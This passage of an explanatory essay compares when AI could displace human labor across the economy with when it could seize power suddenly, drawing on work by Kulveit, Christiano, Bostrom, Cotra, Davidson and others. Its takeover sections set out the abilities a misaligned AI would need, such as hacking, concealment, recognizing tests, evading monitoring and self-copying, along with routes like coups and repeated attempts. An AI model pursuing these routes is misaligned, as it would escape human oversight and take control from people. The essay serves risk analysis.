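# Which comes first: AI able to displace human labor across the economy, or AI able to seize power suddenly?

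## What are the two paths, and what does "first" mean?

Most published accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control over society describe one of two paths. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and people lose influence little by little. In a sudden takeover, AI systems deliberately seize control from humans within days to months.

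The order in which the two become possible affects which path people experience. If an AI could seize power while most people still have jobs, the slow path might never be completed. If machines take over most work long before any of them could defeat a government, people will live through the slow path.

### How the slow path works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Economies, states and cultures do so tolerably well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A firm needs workers, an army needs soldiers and a treasury needs taxpayers, so all of them have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests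 that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The economy depends on people as workers and consumers. Pay for labor has been around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Households can spend mainly because they can do useful work, and firms produce what households will buy. Once AI labor replaces human labor, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have much less reason to produce for them.

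States are a less obvious case. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or other outside income and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government cannot go too far in antagonizing the population it recruits them from. Automated forces would remove both restraints. The comparison with oil states is only suggestive, because even the richest of them still need human officials and soldiers, so no existing country shows what happens when a state doesn't need people at all.

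People would go along with this mostly because of competition. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human soldiers and administrators falls behind its rivals. Workers and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon, which speeds up the replacement. Remedies can backfire too. If the state supports people out of AI revenue, they keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the mildest outcomes the paper describes, people stay rich in absolute terms but lose their say over where society goes. In the most severe, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

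Nothing in this story requires a plot. The drift could happen while every single AI system does what its users asked of it.

### How the sudden path works

A sudden takeover does require AI with aims of its own. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The philosopher Adam Bales defines a takeover as AI systems "actively seizing power", and he keeps it apart from the case in which AI merely makes the world too complex for people to steer. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the usual argument for taking the possibility seriously:

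- Some AI systems will choose their actions in order to promote a goal, either because developers build them that way or because training happens to produce it.
- Power, in the form of money, technology or control of infrastructure, helps with almost any goal, so many such systems will seek it.
- Giving an AI the goals one wants it to have is an unsolved technical problem, so nobody can assume that those goals will leave room for human flourishing.
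- AI systems may by then be numerous, very capable and already at work inside armies and economies, so their attempt might succeed.

Bales thinks this argument is far from decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the argument's steps and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

An AI can seek power without having enough of it to take over. The standard term for having enough is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". In other words, it is a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals combined. Takeover capability is the ability of an AI, or of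 many copies acting together, to gain a decisive strategic advantage against the defenses that exist at the time.

The last clause of that definition matters because the ability needed to take over depends on what the AI is up against. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world can be much harder than destroying it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build AI far beyond human ability, says that to dominate, the leading state would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The paper is about states, but an AI that wanted to dominate everyone would face the same threat. So no fixed level of skill makes takeover possible, and testing an AI on its own could not establish that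 it is able to take over.

The advantage also depends on who controls the AI. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI program might together outproduce the rest of humanity and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different companies and governments control the copies and use them for different ends. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. AI could therefore do most of the work in an economy without any AI being able to seize power.

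Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes one way an AI might get that far ahead, which he calls the classic takeover. An AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, uses that skill to improve itself very quickly, escapes onto the internet, gathers resources in secret and then strikes. The first step is an extreme case of AI research automation, meaning AI that does the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. Such automation could affect which path comes first because it could raise AI abilities steeply inside a few laboratories while work in offices, hospitals and building sites continued much as before.

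### Slow and abrupt failures side by side

Researchers were comparing the two kinds of failure well before the current debate. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described one in which humanity goes out "with a whimper" and another in which it goes out "with a bang".

The whimper happens because machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that can be measured over short periods, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than the things people really care about, such as less crime. Institutions run by machine learning systems get better and better at meeting the measured goals. Human reasoning gradually has less influence on where society is heading, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

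The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training may produce such systems by accident, and they would be hard to spot, since behaving well is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful for years, and society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point, the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

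He thinks failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. The abrupt failure he describes grows out of his slow one, because it requires AI that already runs much of business, policing and the military. He says such broad deployment becomes less likely as AI progress gets faster, and if progress is fast enough, he expects something closer to the stereotype. The order of events therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast it is adopted, and the 2019 post doesn't estimate either speed.

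Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption, which weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Her accumulative path resembles gradual disempowerment, but it ends in collapse, whereas the path in *Gradual Disempowerment* could end with a booming economy over which people have no influence. Her definition also doesn't require AI to do most of the work.

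The slow and sudden paths can also happen in sequence. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) notes that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

### Four dates

"Which path comes first" could refer to when AI becomes able to do each thing or to when it does it, and these can be years apart. Forecasts have a similar ambiguity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive to people forecasting different things: technical capability, deployment or the transformation of society. For the two paths, we need to distinguish four dates.

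**Labor capability** arrives when available AI can do most human work at acceptable quality, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. The date doesn't depend on price, including inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model on a task. An AI that could do an accountant's job for ten times the accountant's salary would count toward labor capability, even though it would replace no accountants.

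**Realized displacement** is the replacement of human workers that has actually happened. It is a rising quantity more than an event, so dating it requires picking a level. The relevant level here is economy-wide displacement, where AI does most paid work in most sectors in place of people, not merely helping them. The deployment gap is the time between labor capability and economy-wide displacement. High inference costs, regulation, or habit would lengthen it.

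**Takeover capability** depends on the defenses an AI faces as well as on what the AI can do. Better security can delay the date when AI becomes able to seize power, and handing an army's logistics to AI can bring that date forward, so the date depends partly on how far AI has displaced human labor.

**An actual takeover attempt** can come before any AI is capable of takeover, though in most stories it comes last. Sotala, in the 2018 essay, imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. Each has to worry that the other will move first, so either might strike early even though it would probably fail. An attempt can also come years after an AI gains the capability, or never, if no AI with the capability has the motive.

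An invented timeline shows how the dates can interleave. Suppose that AI starts from a very small share of paid work in year 0.

| Year | Event | Share of paid work that AI has taken from people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Labor capability: AI can do most jobs acceptably, often at a higher cost than a human worker | 10% |
| 6 | Takeover capability: after two more years of AI research automation, a misaligned AI could overcome existing defenses | 20% |
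| 7 | Takeover attempt | 25% |
| 15 | Economy-wide displacement, if nothing had interrupted it | More than half, across most sectors |

In this table, AI becomes able to displace human labor two years before it becomes able to seize power, but it becomes able to seize power nine years before the displacement has actually happened in workplaces. Both orderings are correct because they compare different things. The numbers could easily have been different. If strong defenses delayed takeover capability until year 20, displacement would finish first, and if automated research brought it forward to year 3, takeover capability would come first on both comparisons.

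According to the preemption argument, some misaligned AI will become able to take over before companies and governments have finished replacing people with machines. That AI would then take over, cutting the slow path short.

The first part of the argument requires takeover capability to come before displacement is complete. It doesn't have to come before labor capability, and in the table it comes two years after. Labor capability matters only indirectly, when someone argues that an AI able to do most human work could already seize power, or could very soon. The second part requires the takeover attempt itself to come before displacement is complete. If the AI in the table had waited until year 16, the slow path would still have run to the end, even though takeover would have been possible for most of the transition.

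## What must AI be able to do to displace human labor across the economy?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work depend on how that ability is defined. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take to arrive.

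### Could a sector run without people?

Cotra's own definitions start from a thought experiment. Suppose nobody could do any work in some sector, such as farming or finance. What would happen to its output? She proposes three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** output would fall by less than 100%. Machines could produce something without people, however little.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people.
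- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

No major sector has ever reached adequacy. In farming, for example, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without workers, and everyone would starve. Cotra guesses that without the machines, yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farming depends on both people and machines. Chess, by contrast, is well past supremacy, since a person who teams up with a chess computer can avoid losing to another computer only by deferring to the machine on every move.

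These thresholds don't measure how many people lose their jobs. Farming once employed most people and now employs a small share of workers in rich countries, but it has not reached adequacy because the remaining workers are indispensable. AI could similarly displace most of the workers in a sector long before it could run the sector alone. But displaced farm workers found other jobs, and to displace labor across the economy, AI has to take most of those jobs too.

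Employers, however, don't need AI supremacy to replace workers. A company will let a worker go once she costs more than the value she adds, even if she still adds some.

### Why Cotra puts AI research first

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which gives her six milestones. She uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, chip factories, the equipment in those factories and power plants. She expects these two domains to set the pace for all the others.

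She expects research adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it has already happened. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. She guesses that today's AI agents (systems that do long tasks on their own) would get badly stuck if left alone, and that progress would stop within weeks. She puts research parity a couple of years after adequacy. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks this would bring supremacy within another year.

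In her account, research comes first because it produces the AI that learns to do everything else. The resulting systems would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, such as controlling a robot, mining or making semiconductors. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

How soon AI could displace human labor across the economy depends heavily on how long automated research takes to produce AI that learns new trades quickly. If that took a long time, AI companies could automate their own research while AI stayed poor at most other jobs.

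Cotra's last milestone is supremacy in AI production. It would require such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that she expects it to bring supremacy at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as launching something into space or blowing something up. Every country would by then depend on a fully automated military, and a takeover would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted one. Economy-wide displacement doesn't have to wait for production supremacy, as the example of farming shows. If it did, takeover capability would arrive no later than displacement.

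### AI that beats the best experts

Ryan Greenblatt uses another threshold, top-expert-dominating AI, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). An employer would certainly choose such an AI over the best human expert in any reasonably important research field, leaving aside manual work.

An AI can replace an ordinary accountant without outdoing the world's best one, so requiring AI to outperform the best humans at cognitive work is too strict a test of whether it can displace human labor. The test is also too lenient, because an AI that outdoes every accountant and physicist may still be unable to lay bricks.

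Greenblatt also adapts Cotra's notion of parity, saying that AI reaches it in a domain when firing all the people would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. He applies this to AI research and to a much larger domain he calls "AI stack + conflict", which covers everything needed to maintain and improve AI production and to win wars, including construction, mining, manufacturing, military strategy and logistics. He gives his median dates, as of March 2026, alongside Cotra's.

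| Threshold | Includes physical work? | Cotra's median | Greenblatt's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | No | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | None given | About 3.5 years after his date for research parity |
| Parity in AI production | Yes | Mid 2032 | Late 2034 (his version adds war) |

Subtracting one median date from another exaggerates the wait between milestones. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate, pushing later medians further out. Greenblatt's median for the wait between research parity and top-expert-dominating AI is about 1.75 years, assuming that research parity arrives before 2035, which is half the difference between his median dates for the two milestones. He also warns that his numbers are unstable and that he had changed them noticeably within the previous week.

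No row of the table is the same as labor capability, because many people work in shops, schools, restaurants and nursing homes, which are outside both AI research and the industries that make chips and weapons.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

An older approach tries to cover the whole economy. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does those tasks.

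The starting point was far beyond the AI of the time, which Davidson thought could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to labor, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

He measured the distance between 20% and 100% in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the training algorithms. For example, one calculation with 2025 algorithms might do as much as ten with 2020 algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

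In a simple calculation that left out help from AI, effective compute grew about threefold a year and took eight years to cross the gap. A fuller model with more bottlenecks raised this to twelve years, and letting AI speed up research and economic growth cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs, and the median was about three years. His personal estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

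AI would become able to displace human labor across the economy somewhere between Davidson's 20% and 100% marks for cognitive work. The exact point hardly matters if AI goes from 20% to 100% in a few months, but if that takes twenty years, AI could be capable of half of all cognitive work for a long time without being capable of most jobs. Davidson also believed that AI at the 100% mark could very likely disempower humanity permanently, which leaves open how far below that mark AI might become able to seize power.

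His percentages describe what AI could do, and the model ignores delays in putting it to use.

### A job with nine tasks out of ten automated

The share of tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to the share of jobs it can take. Suppose ten people in an office handle insurance claims. Each claim involves ten four-hour tasks, so each person finishes one claim in a 40-hour week. Now suppose AI can do nine of the tasks instantly and for free, but only a person can do the tenth, visiting the damaged property.

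Each claim now takes four hours of human work, so one person can handle ten claims a week. The number of jobs depends on the number of claims. If the office still gets ten a week, it needs one person, and nine people lose their jobs. If lower prices bring in 30 claims, it needs three people. If they bring in 100, all ten people keep their jobs and spend the entire week visiting properties.

Output per person can rise at most tenfold, no matter how good the AI becomes at the other nine tasks. If the visit had taken 20 of the original 40 hours, output per person could at most have doubled. And if everyone quit, the office would finish no claims, so it would still fall short of Cotra's adequacy even with 90% of its tasks automated.

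Automating the visit would remove the limit, and the office would then need no staff, however many claims it received. Real jobs are less rigid, and a real office might accept photographs instead of visits. But the example shows why an AI that performs impressively on separate tasks may replace few people. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that relying on ever more complex benchmarks to predict job automation is fundamentally flawed.

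### Gradual and sudden replacement

Bottlenecks also affect which firms survive. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and copies of an AI form competing firms. The three economists and computer scientists, all at Google DeepMind, stress that the model is theoretical and not a forecast.

A firm in their main example needs two skills, coding and writing. If the average skill levels of its workers are *x* and *y*, its competence is

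2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*).

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than the two together.

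In the example, AI that only matches the average individual leaves all fourteen people employed but lowers their pay. A specialist's wage drops from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one copy of the AI.

Workers in the model differ in coordination as well as competence. Coordination is how well they work with others, and it determines how efficient a firm remains as it grows. Whether people lose their jobs gradually or suddenly depends on how the two abilities combine. Let *a*(*h*) be the highest output per worker that a firm can achieve when a share *h* of its workers are people and the rest are AI copies. Let *w* be the lowest wage people will accept and *r* the cost of running one AI copy.

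**Gradual replacement** happens when people and AI produce more in mixed firms than they would apart, typically because each is strong where the other is weak. In mathematical terms, the curve *a*(*h*) bends downward (it is concave). As the AI improves, firms employ a smaller and smaller share of people. The share reaches zero when

1 + *a*′(0)/*a*(0) ≤ *w*/*r*.

For an all-AI firm, hiring people stops being worthwhile once the first person hired would add no more output per dollar than another AI copy.

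**Sudden replacement** happens when mixing people and AI makes firms less productive, as it can when one side is both more competent and better at coordinating. The curve then bends upward, and people and AI work in separate firms. Everyone has a job as long as all-human firms get more output for their money than all-AI firms (*a*(1)/*w* > *a*(0)/*r*). When the inequality reverses, all the human firms close.

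Imas and colleagues give numerical examples of gradual and sudden displacement. In the gradual example, the AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and a mixed firm steadily reduces its specialists to zero as the AI's score on both skills rises from 3 to about 3.3. The last specialists to leave still score 9 in their own field. In the sudden example, the AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. At about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. The curve can also change shape as AI improves, so unemployment could rise slowly for a while and then jump.

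Today's AI coordinates poorly by this standard. Estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, cited in the paper, imply that doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by roughly 40 to 60%, though the estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner. A small improvement in coordination could push an economy already close to the threshold past it, and tests of individual models might not detect the improvement. Such a sudden change would leave less time for a takeover to interrupt the slow path. But many copies of an AI would also need to coordinate to take over, so the same improvement could bring takeover capability closer.

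### What physical work adds

Davidson's framework counts the mental part of manual jobs as cognitive tasks. When a plumber looks under a sink, working out what is wrong is a cognitive task, but tightening the pipe is not. AI could therefore do 100% of cognitive tasks, and many manual jobs would still need a person for the physical work.

Removing that bottleneck takes robots that are both skilled and numerous enough. A company can start another copy of a program wherever it has spare chips, but people or machines have to build, deliver and repair every robot. A few robots that could do a plumber's job well would show that the ability exists, but replacing plumbers would take a great many.

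Opinions differ widely on how long after parity in AI research AI would reach parity in AI production. Cotra's median for production parity comes only about two and a half years after her median for research parity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee believes it might never happen. They discuss, among other things, the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the tacit knowledge that workers have but have never written down.

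That kind of self-sufficiency is much more than economy-wide displacement requires. Machines could do most paid work in most sectors while some people still repaired the equipment in chip factories. But displacement also has to reach jobs that contribute nothing to AI's survival, such as cutting hair or looking after toddlers. In some of these jobs, customers may want a person even when a robot does the work just as well.

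## What must AI be able to do to seize power suddenly?

An AI would need far fewer skills to seize power than to displace workers in every sector. It would not need to cut hair, repair a sink or look after a toddler, for example. But it would have to be good enough at the skills it did need to beat people who were trying to stop it.

Nobody has established what an AI must be able to do to seize power suddenly. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), experts disagree about which abilities an AI would need to escape human control, which smaller skills make up each one, and how good the AI would have to be at them.

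The published lists also have different purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on AI that gets out of anyone's control. Its list of useful abilities, which it says is incomplete, includes acting autonomously, deceiving people, predicting what they think, persuading them, recognizing tests, evading monitoring and making copies of itself. An AI with all of these might escape from its developers while still being far from able to defeat an army. Takeover capability means being able to win as well as escape, so lists written for takeover tend to add weapons, new technology and AI research.

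### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom drew up such a list in *Superintelligence*. Grace summarizes it in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), another set of notes for her reading group. An AI that wanted to control the world might find six "superpowers" particularly important:

- **Intelligence amplification**, to make itself smarter.
- **Strategizing**, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- **Social manipulation**, to win support and talk its way out of human control.
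- **Hacking**, to steal money and computing hardware or to escape.
- **Technology research**, to create military force and surveillance.
- **Economic productivity**, to earn the money that a takeover would cost.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A program that hacked better than any human wouldn't qualify if the world's security teams, with all their software, could hold it off.

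An AI wouldn't need all six superpowers from the start, because one can lead to others. An AI that was very good at AI research could improve its own social skills. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with extraordinary social skills could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with ordinary social skills might do the same if it had a lot of money from business or hacking. If that's right, one superpower plus basic competence elsewhere might be enough to begin with.

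The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans spectacularly powerful, and Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer may be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. His objection is a good reason not to infer takeover capability from tests of general intelligence, though it is weaker against an AI that is superhuman at strategy in particular.

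### Better than the best groups of people

The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for exactly that kind of AI. Its author calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if it is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. At present, such action requires at least:

- predicting how people and organizations will behave;
- social skills, including persuasion, delegation and building coalitions;
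- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan as circumstances change.

The people who have these skills tend to be top executives, military officers and statesmen, and the author especially fears attempts to build AI that does their jobs.

This definition leaves out many skills that matter for employment. The author says the AI doesn't need to be able to physically solve a Rubik's Cube, because it can pay or persuade a person to do it. Robots' inability to lay bricks could delay displacement in construction for years, but an AI that needed a wall could hire a bricklayer.

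The author expects existential risk from AI to arrive no sooner than the first agents that match humans at strategy, and probably soon after that. One commenter objected that an agent running on his laptop with little money would threaten nobody, and that even the most capable groups of people are not very powerful without resources. The author replied that the definition already includes resources, so a laptop agent would qualify only if it could act on the scale of those groups. The commenter granted that an AI with superior strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

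An AI could do a fair amount of damage without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Even the most capable groups of humans have never taken over the world, partly because other groups resist them. An AI slightly more capable than those groups could outmaneuver any single company or government and still lose to several acting together.

### TakeOverBench's four scenarios

Two advocacy groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched a website in January 2026 to track how close AI is to being able to take over. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, explains that it uses nine dangerous abilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). TakeOverBench assigns some of these abilities to each of four scenarios:

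| Scenario | Abilities the AI would need |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including long-term planning, cyber offense, situational awareness and self-proliferation (copying itself and surviving on its own) |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Six, including the same four |
| Collusion among AI systems in powerful positions | Long-term planning, situational awareness and political strategy |
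| Self-improvement | AI development |

The last two lists are short for different reasons. AI systems that already hold powerful positions don't have to break in anywhere or copy themselves in secret, because people have given them access. A self-improving AI starts with one ability but acquires others before it takes over.

TakeOverBench can only measure these abilities indirectly. For political strategy, its *Benchmarks* uses a forecasting test, and an AI could predict an election well without being able to win one. Otto also concedes that nobody knows exactly where the danger thresholds are.

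### Which abilities could an AI do without?

**Strategy and long-term planning** are the hardest abilities to replace. An AI with money, hacking skills or new weapons would still have to use them in the right order against opponents who respond. It could gain this ability through self-improvement, but would need it by the time it acted.

It is unclear how far ahead an AI would have to plan to seize power. On TakeOverBench, an AI originally got full marks for planning if it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In the comments on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, someone writing on METR's behalf objected that METR didn't consider eight hours enough for takeover and used 40 hours as a working lower bound. The commenter then called 40 hours an initial guess at when to start worrying, and noted that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes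 only about a week of work. The site switched to 40 hours within days of its launch. Because 40 hours is only a lower bound, even a perfect score would be a warning sign and not proof that an AI could take over.

**Persuasion and coalition building** are very useful but partly replaceable. Money buys a lot of cooperation, and an AI that controls a machine doesn't have to persuade its operator. Persuasion also depends on access. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that AI can produce propaganda at scale but needs an audience and a place on the platforms people use to have much political influence.

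The coalition might not have to be large. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize a state by building weapons, hacking military systems or planning a more traditional coup. A companion forum post, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that these scenarios apply largely unchanged to AI acting for itself. It suggests that the best way for a person to take over the world might be to first seize the country that leads in AI, then expand from there. An AI taking this route would not have to overpower every country at once, though it would still face other countries' nuclear weapons later.

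**Cyber offense** could give an AI money, computing power and a way out of its developers' control. It suits AI unusually well because whole operations take place online. But in the collusion scenario, an AI doesn't need it, because people have already given it the access it would otherwise have to steal. Cyber offense is also unlikely to be enough on its own, because people can disconnect machines they no longer trust.

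**Research that yields new technology** is the most disputed requirement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that treats it as essential. According to this doctrine, whoever automates AI research first gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. They can then develop military technology that gives them a decisive strategic advantage, such as defenses that make nuclear retaliation ineffective.

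Supporters of what the paper calls the "replacement doctrine" disagree. They expect AI to take over some or even most human tasks without producing any technology that lets one side prevail over all others. If they are right, AI could displace labor across the economy and still be unable to seize power through new technology. It would need another route, such as gaining control of existing weapons. An AI therefore needs new technology only if it has to defeat existing armies from outside.

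**Concealment** matters only while people could still stop the AI if they noticed what it was doing. An AI that had to prepare for months would badly need it, including the ability to tell when it was being tested.

An AI would need to use these abilities together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it would have to combine several abilities over extended periods in real-world conditions, and judged that the systems of early 2026 could not do this. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still judged that AI was not capable enough for loss of control, but it based this on the earlier report.

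Tests reveal little about such combinations. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties.

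### The threshold moves

An AI that could have taken over may lose that ability when the defenders get better AI, whereas an AI accountant gets no worse at its job when other people's AI improves.

The danger of a sudden takeover depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the AI that defenders have. Suppose an AI can find 50 flaws in a power company's software, enough to shut the company down. If the company runs the same AI first and repairs all 50, the attacker can no longer shut it down, even though it is as skilled as before. But if the attacker is a newer model that only its developer has, the company's older model may find only 40 of the flaws, leaving 10 unrepaired.

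A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* called the definition of a strategically superhuman agent a moving goalpost. He argued that if AI tools keep making groups of people better at strategy, AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever overtaking them. The post's author accepted this in principle but has little hope that it will happen, because AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements. The exceptions would be changes to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces.

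Barnett and Scher (2025) are also pessimistic about keeping defenses ahead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that some new technologies are much easier to use as weapons than to defend against, with biology as their main example. In such fields, attackers would still have the advantage if defenders had the same AI.

People can also change the rules that an AI relies on to gain power. Members of Grace's reading group discussed an AI that gathered much of the world's wealth by trading shares. One replied that governments would shut the stock markets before they tolerated such dominance, and that buyers would have to sign for shares on paper, in person. Wealth held within human institutions is useful only while those institutions honor it, so an AI would have to convert it into something harder to take away, or act before anyone responded.

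### Who would keep the power on?

The research group AI Impacts argues against the idea of an AI that suddenly kills everyone, because an AI that won a conflict with humanity could destroy itself by losing the people who keep it running. Data centers need electricity, and people run the power plants, repair the grid and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge this takes is the unwritten kind that Cotra and Lee discuss.

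Suppose chips last six years and an AI's chips are of evenly mixed ages. If no factory could replace them, the AI would lose a sixth of them each year and half in three years, though the power grid might well fail sooner.

Even if a capable AI could learn to do all of this work itself, AI Impacts argues, it couldn't be confident of success without practicing, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. The post adds that the AI couldn't easily persuade or force everyone with the relevant skills to teach it, since they are numerous and scattered around the world. One reader objected that the post exaggerates these difficulties because it doesn't include a serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view. For example, chips last several years, which would give the AI time to learn.

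The argument is strongest against killing everyone at the outset, which a takeover doesn't require. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. Seizing power requires only the second and third, in some form. As a commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out, an AI that had control would have no need to hurry.

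An AI could take over while it still depended on human workers, provided it could keep them working. In that case, people might still have their jobs after losing control. The AI would have to guard against strikes and sabotage by these workers, so keeping power could be harder than seizing it. To get rid of them, it would have to wait until machines could do the essential work, and by then AI would probably have displaced much of the workforce.

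### The two thresholds compared

| | Displacing labor across the economy | Seizing power suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadth** | Most kinds of paid work, including much manual work | A few strategic and technical abilities, with people hired or persuaded to do the rest |
| **Peak skill** | About that of a competent worker in each job | Enough to beat the strongest human groups, acting together and using their own AI |
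| **Reliability** | Mistakes must cost less than the AI saves, and people can correct many of them | A single discovered mistake could lead people to shut the AI down |
| **Scale** | Enough chips and robots to staff most sectors | Enough coordinated copies to overcome the defenses, possibly far fewer |
| **Permission** | Employers must choose to use AI, and regulators and customers must accept it | Nobody has to agree to the takeover, but the AI must be given access or gain it |

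How reliable an AI must be to seize power depends on how people respond to failed attempts. It gets only one chance if people shut down every copy after its first serious attempt. But if they treat the failure as a software fault and restart the system, it may get many chances, and a much less reliable AI could eventually succeed.

The authority people give AI systems also links the two paths. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends giving AI systems only the tools and authority that their tasks require. That makes a takeover harder, but many jobs require a lot of authority. An AI that runs a country's electricity grid can replace more engineers than one that only advises them, and it wouldn't have to break into the grid because it would already control it.

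## Would an AI that can do most jobs already be able to take over?

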